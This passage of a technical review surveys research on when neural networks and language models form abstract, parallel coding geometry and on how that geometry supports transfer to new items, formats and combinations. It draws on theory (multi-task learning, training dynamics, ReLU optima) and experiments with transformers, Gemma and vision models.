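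Even with examples in the prompt, a model may apply a concept without being able to state it. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) generated items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled them using a hidden concept that involved at most four of those attributes. Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights read 100 or 200 labelled items. They predicted the labels of new items with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83, but the concepts they stated had an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.63 when applied to new items, where chance is 0.50. The models listed nearly every attribute as relevant and never identified exactly the right set.

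This gap could mean that the models represent the concept but can't describe it. They could instead be comparing new items with similar ones in the prompt, without representing the concept. Liu and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

They also trained a smaller model to state concepts that require at least m of several conditions to hold. It then stated 96% of new concepts correctly, but its score on predicting labels fell from 0.64 to chance. Training on both skills raised both scores to at least 0.97. A model that can state a concept therefore can't necessarily apply it.

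### What was held out in each test

Transfer is most reliable when only the items change, with negation scope as the main exception. Function vectors work on words that were not in the prompts they came from, and Zeng and Wang's rule classifiers transferred to left-out nonsense words with almost no loss. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that middle-layer states also align between vocabularies that share no words but follow the same symbolic rule.

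**New combinations of item and rule.** There is good evidence that readouts generalize to new combinations, but less evidence that the models themselves do. In the hidden-rule task, the left-out combinations are new only to the classifier, because the model has usually seen all eight in the prompt. The country code in Hong and colleagues' study passed a stricter test, since it worked with a different type of question and answer, though they searched for heads with this property. Liu and colleagues' model, trained on both skills, scored at least 0.94 on stating and applying concepts that require all conditions or any one of them. But these concepts are the two extremes of "at least m", so they are not entirely new.

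**New formats.** Task representations transfer less well the more the format changes. Transfer is nearly complete between templates that name the same task, and partial between instructions and examples. Function vectors taken from French prompts carry the relation over to English prompts, but also favour French answers. Function vectors transfer worst from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Concept vectors do better there, as long as the prompt already contains the concept.

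**New composite tasks.** Transfer is weakest and least predictable here. Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for tasks on lists of words. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, they calculated

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

where "last-copy" repeats the last item, and so on. This gives exactly the vector for the new task only if going from "first" to "last" causes the same shift for copying as for capitals, which is the kind of regularity that PS measures. The combined vector reached an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a vector extracted directly from examples of the new task and 0.32 for ten examples in the prompt. But for translating the last word into French it reached only 0.06, against 0.45 with examples. Over eight such tasks, the averages were 0.43 for combined vectors, 0.31 for extracted ones and 0.60 for examples.

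Other evidence on composite tasks is also mixed. Activating the lexical task heads of both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance on Yang and colleagues' two-step tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks and of a task that combined them. The models usually had limited success because they had trouble recognizing the combination and choosing the right skills from the examples. A model therefore gains little from having representations that can be combined if it doesn't recognize which ones the task requires.

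## Why training would produce abstract geometry

Nobody designed language models to have parallel coding directions, so any parallelism in their hidden states must have come from ordinary training. Theory and experiments on small networks suggest that it arises because, when many outputs depend on the same few variables, giving each variable its own direction is an efficient way to produce all of them.

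### Many tasks over the same variables

Johnston and Fusi tested this idea on stimuli described by five continuous variables. A first network mixed the variables into a code with roughly 190 dimensions, in which only about 4% of units responded to any one stimulus. A linear classifier can learn nearly any category from this code, but a classifier trained on one half of the stimulus space fails on the other half.

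They then trained a second network to answer several yes-or-no questions about each stimulus, using the scrambled code as input. Each question split the five-dimensional space of variables with a random flat boundary. To measure abstraction in the layer before the output, they trained a readout on stimuli from one half of the space and tested it on the other half. When the network had trained on eight questions, a classifier for a new category was right on over 90% of the left-out stimuli. With nine, a linear regression explained over 80% of the variance in a variable's exact value, although the network had trained only on yes-or-no answers.

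The network unscrambled the code because the answers are related, even though the scrambled code already supported all the classifications. The answers to the fifteen questions all depend on five variables, so they vary mainly along about five dimensions. Training strengthens the part of the hidden activity that a linear readout can turn into these answers, and that part has about as many dimensions as there are questions or variables, whichever is smaller. With one question, the activity collapses onto a single line and loses most other information.

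Training only on questions without this shared structure did not produce an abstract code. To make such questions, Johnston and Fusi cut the space into boxes and assigned each box to "yes" or "no" at random, so the answers to two such questions were nearly unrelated. When the network learned 15 flat-boundary questions together with 45 of these irregular ones, the code stayed strongly abstract, with some nonlinear distortion. The monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus had a similar mixture of abstract structure and distortion.

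Learning the parts of a task separately can also help. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a task that combines three rules: which feature to attend to, how to compare two stimuli, and which finger to respond with. Each rule has four versions, which gives 64 combinations. They trained small networks on exercises with only one or two rules, then tested them on the full task without further training.

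| Exercises before the test | Accuracy on the 64 combinations (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One rule at a time | 32% |
| Two rules at a time | 71% |
| Both kinds | 92% |

During training on both kinds, PS and accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstract code directly helped the networks generalize. It is weak evidence, because the correlation compares earlier and later stages of the same training, and almost anything the network learns will increase over that time. The table also shows that adding one-rule exercises to two-rule ones raised accuracy by 21 points without significantly increasing PS, which counts against a simple link between the two.

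Ito and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. PS for the feature rule was highest in sensory areas, for the comparison rule in association areas, and for the finger rule in motor areas. In a network with three hidden layers, PS for the three rules peaked in the same order. This similarity is not very surprising, since any system doing this task has to process the stimulus before it can choose a finger.

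### Sequences of noisy evidence

Johnston and Fusi's networks received each stimulus once and without noise. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, extended the idea to networks that process a sequence. At each of 20 steps, the network receives a noisy, nonlinearly distorted measurement of a hidden point with D coordinates. At the end, it reports which side of each of several flat boundaries the point is on.

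They prove that if a network gives the correct probability for every answer, its internal state must contain the best estimate of the hidden point. This holds when there are at least D questions, the questions' boundaries point in enough different directions to cover the whole space, and the measurements are noisy.

The argument works like finding a position from distances. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the network has seen four measurements, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 0.84 that the point is to the right of a vertical line, its estimate must be 0.1 to the right of that line. A probability of 0.98 would put it 0.2 to the right. The probability that the point is above a horizontal line gives the estimate's height in the same way. The two probabilities together determine the estimate, so a network that outputs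 both must contain the information in the estimate.

Without noise, the correct probability is always 0 or 1 and contains no information about distance. This explains why recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from step to step, generalized better when Vafidis and colleagues trained them with more noise, even though the networks made more mistakes during training. With enough noise, three questions worked as well as twelve.

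If the outputs come from an S-shaped function of a weighted sum, as is usual, the estimate is also approximately linearly readable. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation abstract, but a linear readout that works in every condition doesn't guarantee parallel coding directions. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, the first component always gives the shape, even at k = 1, where PS is 0. The theorem guarantees that a valid readout exists, but not that a classifier trained on only some of the conditions will find it.

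In experiments with two coordinates, Vafidis and colleagues tested transfer by training a linear readout on three quadrants of the space and testing it on the fourth. In recurrent networks, the median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the readout was trained on all four. Small GPT-2-type transformers did very well with only two questions, the minimum in the theorem. Their directions for different coordinates were also nearly perpendicular once there were as many questions as coordinates, whereas recurrent networks needed many more questions. In both kinds of network, the number of questions needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, although the number of regions in the space grows exponentially.

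### A theorem about the best solution

Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove a stronger result for a simpler case. Their network has one hidden layer, and training minimizes the squared error of its outputs plus a small penalty on the squared weights. They make these assumptions:

- The outputs are the variables themselves, each +1 or −1, and every combination of values is equally common.
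- The inputs for different combinations are uncorrelated, or they vary at least as much with the variables as with anything else that distinguishes them.
- The hidden layer has at least two units per variable. The units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output 0 for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged.

Under these assumptions, PS equals 1 for every variable at every global minimum, meaning every setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. All inputs with the same combination of values also end up at a single point in the hidden layer. The argument has four steps:

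1. For any pattern of hidden activity, one can calculate the cheapest weights that produce it and the best output weights for reading it. This leaves a loss that depends only on how strongly each hidden unit responds to each training example.
2. The order of the units makes no difference, so a distribution over response patterns can replace the list of units.
3. In terms of this distribution, the loss is convex, like a bowl. Any distribution that meets the condition for a minimum is therefore a global minimum.
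4. That condition allows only response patterns with the best balance between the cost of their weights and their usefulness for the outputs. In these patterns, a unit responds equally to all examples with one value of one variable, and not at all to the rest.

Four units are enough to represent the coloured shapes, one each for square, circle, red and blue. A red square then has the activity (1, 0, 1, 0), a red circle (0, 1, 1, 0), a blue square (1, 0, 0, 1) and a blue circle (0, 1, 0, 1). Going from circle to square changes the activity by (1, −1, 0, 0) for either colour, so the coding directions for shape are parallel.

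A network with one unit for each of the four combinations would also give perfect answers, but it needs larger weights. If the four inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the squared weights add up to at least 10.1 for this network and 8.8 for the one with a unit per value. Without the bias weights, which give each unit a constant input, both minimums would be 11.3. There is therefore a preference for an abstract code, but it can be slight, at least when the inputs do not favour such a code.

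Wang and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of units in the limit of very wide layers. With activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, such as tanh, PS is still 1, but single units usually respond to several variables at once. So a population can have the same geometry whether or not its units are specialized. For deeper networks, they prove only that an abstract solution is a local minimum, so training might not reach it.

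The theorem covers training in which the variables are the only targets. With three variables, its solution is a perfectly factorized box, unlike the representations found in the monkeys. Johnston and Fusi's mixture of regular and irregular questions may be a better model of what a brain has to learn.

### How parallelism develops during training

Real training may stop before it reaches a minimum, and its targets may not be cleanly separate variables. Yang and colleagues, whose formula links PS to transfer error, calculated how PS changes throughout training. They again used two binary variables, such as shape and colour. The symbol ν denotes the strength of the interaction relative to shape, with νx for the inputs and νy for the targets.

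Their basic model is a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden activity. The shape, colour and interaction parts then develop separately. The strength λ of each part in the hidden layer follows

dλ/dt = 2γ λ λx λy / (1 + γλ)²

where λx and λy are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and targets, and γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is smaller. While γλ is small, λ grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λxλy. Once γλ is large, the growth slows and λ becomes proportional to √(λxλy t). The ratio of interaction to shape in the hidden layer therefore approaches √(νxνy), which gives

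final PS = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy))

Suppose the interaction is as strong as shape in the inputs (νx = 1) and a quarter as strong in the targets (νy = 0.25). The square root is then 0.5, and the final PS is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. If the targets contain no interaction (νy = 0), the final PS is 1, even though the inputs have a PS of 0.

The targets have more influence on the ratio in the last hidden layer as the number of hidden layers, L, increases. This ratio approaches νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1)), assuming all layers amplify each part equally.

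| νx | νy | PS of inputs | PS of targets | Final PS, one hidden layer | Final PS, nine hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Depth increases parallelism only if the targets are more parallel than the inputs. In that case, the parallelism score (PS) also rises from layer to layer within a network.

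The size of the initial weights doesn't affect the final PS in this model, but it affects how high PS rises during training. In the first row of the table, shape initially grows four times as fast as the interaction. If both start at γλ = 0.01, PS is about 0.90 by the time shape reaches γλ = 1. If both start at γλ = 10⁻⁶, PS is above 0.999 at that point, because shape has had longer to outgrow the interaction. The interaction catches up later, and PS falls towards 1/3. The smaller the initial weights, the longer PS stays near 1, so a network whose training stops early can look perfectly abstract even if further training would make it less abstract.

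Yang and colleagues checked these predictions in small image-recognition networks that break many of the model's assumptions. Smaller initial weights gave a higher maximum PS, and final PS was higher in deeper networks and in later layers within a network. The exact formula does not apply to such networks, so the results match the predictions only in the direction of the effects.

### Why nonlinearities weaken parallelism

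A linear network can't create an interaction that its inputs don't contain, but a nonlinear unit can. Take a ReLU whose input is s + c, with s = ±1 for shape and c = ±1 for colour. It outputs 2 for a red square and 0 for everything else, which is the same as

0.5 + 0.5s + 0.5c + 0.5sc

The input has no interaction component, but in the output the interaction component is as strong as the shape component. Changing the shape now affects the output only for red items.

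Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks whose units receive Gaussian inputs, the nonlinearity multiplies PS by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLUs, their "leaky" variants and one S-shaped function. The ReLU networks in Wang and colleagues' theorem still reach a PS of 1 because each unit in the optimal network responds to a single variable, so the nonlinearity does not mix variables.

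The two theories give corresponding conditions on the inputs for ReLU networks to reach perfect parallelism. With clean targets, Yang and colleagues find that the final PS before the nonlinearity is 1 only if νx is at most 1, meaning the inputs vary at least as much with shape as with the interaction. If νx is larger, PS falls, approaching −1 as the interaction comes to dominate the inputs. ReLU networks therefore depend more on input geometry than linear networks, in which clean targets would give a PS of 1 for any νx.

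To test the effect of nonlinearities in a language model, Yang and colleagues used Gemma 4 E2B, which has 35 layers. They used 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, such as "water" and "agua". Each word pair gives a coding direction for the language, and PS for a language pair is the average cosine over all 3,160 pairs of its directions. They then replaced the nonlinear function in the last layer's feed-forward part with a linear one and read the final hidden states again.

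| Average over 18 language pairs | Original model | Last nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| PS | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Accuracy of a language probe on 40 new word pairs | 0.944 | 0.953 |

PS rose for all 18 language pairs, and probe accuracy stayed the same or improved for all but French and Spanish, where it fell from 0.850 to 0.838. The consistent rise in PS fits the theory, but the practical gain is small. Each test has 80 words (forty pairs), so the average improvement is less than one word, and the drop for French and Spanish is exactly one word. Removing the nonlinearity also changes the size of the layer's update, which could affect PS. Comparing the removal with other changes of the same size would separate these effects.

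The original model's probe accuracy of 0.944 also shows that a probe can be accurate even when PS is low. A PS of 0.207 means the individual coding directions differ a lot, but their average can still separate the languages well.

### Hidden factors in next-token prediction

Most of these results rely on training targets that specify the variables or are simple functions of them, but a language model learns only to predict the next token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether next-token prediction is enough to produce abstract geometry.

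The training sequences come from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emits one of three or four symbols, and each combination of the five symbols has its own token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The model receives these tokens as arbitrary numbers that don't indicate which tokens share a symbol.

To predict well, the model must track what the sequence so far implies about each process's hidden state. It can represent all combinations of states together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions because each of the five processes has three dimensions. If the processes are independent, the model can instead track each one separately in two dimensions, ten in total, without losing any information.

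Small transformers learned the second kind of representation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their hidden states, while the joint representation would have needed 135. Varying one process at a time showed that the five processes had nearly perpendicular subspaces. Models with 480-dimensional hidden states gave similar results, so a lack of dimensions can't explain this result. The input token vectors were already organized by the hidden symbols.

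The transformers again learned a factored representation in a second experiment, where the processes were not strictly independent. The processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbols of those before it, but the observed tokens still contained everything needed to track each process separately.

In a third experiment, some tokens were replaced by random ones, and the model had no way to tell which. What a token implies about each of the five processes then depends on whether the token was genuine, so tracking the processes separately loses information. The transformers still began by compressing their hidden states to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens, they stayed near ten. With more random tokens, they gradually added dimensions and their predictions improved.

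Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factored representations, but the order of events also has a simpler explanation. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, the parts of a representation that help most in predicting the targets grow first, and weaker interactions catch up later. If tracking each process separately accounts for most of the gain in prediction, a transformer may learn to do that first for the same reason.

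### What new combinations require

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approach the question from the other side. Instead of asking what training produces, they ask what a representation must look like for a linear readout to handle combinations it never saw, such as a person on top of a cat. They set three requirements:

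- The readout must be able to give every combination of answers.
- A readout trained on any permitted subset of combinations must classify all of them correctly.
- Readouts trained on different permitted subsets must assign the same probabilities to every input.

They prove that, for two-valued variables and readouts trained by gradient descent, the representation must then be a sum of one vector per variable, and the coding directions for different variables must be perpendicular. With k variables, the result holds if the permitted subsets contain one combination and k others that each differ from it in a single variable, or if they contain any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations.

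The proof uses the fact that gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. If the probabilities can't depend on the choice of training examples, every example must lie exactly on the edge of that margin. A classifier's score for shape therefore can't change with colour, so changing the shape always adds the same vector to the representation, perpendicular to the vector added by changing the colour.

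The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on the third requirement. For the coloured shapes with k = 0.5, PS is only 0.6, but without noise a widest-margin classifier trained on any three of the four conditions still labels the fourth correctly for both shape and colour. Only its confidence changes. A representation must thus be roughly parallel to give correct answers on new combinations, but exactly parallel and perpendicular to give identical probabilities. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the third requirement is an idealization.

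Existing vision models represent combinations of variables only partly as a sum of one vector per variable. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, such a sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Coding directions for different variables had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on others. Probes did better on unseen combinations when the model's representations were closer to a perfect sum, though models that are better overall might simply score higher on both measures.

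The proof also assumes a fixed model in which the representation of an input depends on that input alone. This assumption holds for an image model but not for a language model, whose hidden state for "zir" depends on all the earlier lines.

### Variables that a prompt defines

In all these experiments, the variables stay the same throughout training, so the weights can develop a direction for colour or for one of the hidden processes over many batches of examples. But a prompt can define a new variable. In the hidden-rule task, rule 1 might mean, for one session only, that baf and teq go with left, and the weights cannot contain a direction for that in advance.

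The theories can still apply to what different prompts have in common. Every session, whatever its words, shares one variable, which is whether the original or the reversed answers are currently correct. Fine-tuning on sessions whose words keep changing, which raised PS in Zeng and Wang's models, could teach a model a direction for this variable. The base models had no such training, but ordinary text also has hidden conditions that last for a while and then change, such as who is speaking, and the models may reuse a direction they learned for one of these. However, Yan and colleagues' small networks represented unfamiliar tasks mostly outside the plane they used for common ones, so the geometry of familiar variables doesn't necessarily extend to new ones.

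The theories also suggest that timing matters. Once the model has read the word, the correct answer depends on the combination of rule and word, and knowing the rule alone does not help predict it. In Yang and colleagues' terms, νy is infinite, and training on this step alone would push PS for the rule towards −1 in a linear network.

Before the word appears, the situation resembles Johnston and Fusi's. Any of the four words could come next, and the answer to each depends on the same rule, so a single code for the rule is useful for all four. This fits the finding that the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex represented the rule abstractly before the image appeared but not afterwards. Encoding the rule in advance is less useful to a transformer, because its attention can still look up the earlier lines once the word appears.

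One could test this by training small transformers on hidden-rule sessions and varying how many things depend on the rule. In one version, only the answer would depend on it. In others, the rule would also determine the reward size or which words are likely to come next. If shared use makes a code abstract, PS and CCGP for the rule should rise with the number of things that depend on it, even among models that answer equally well.
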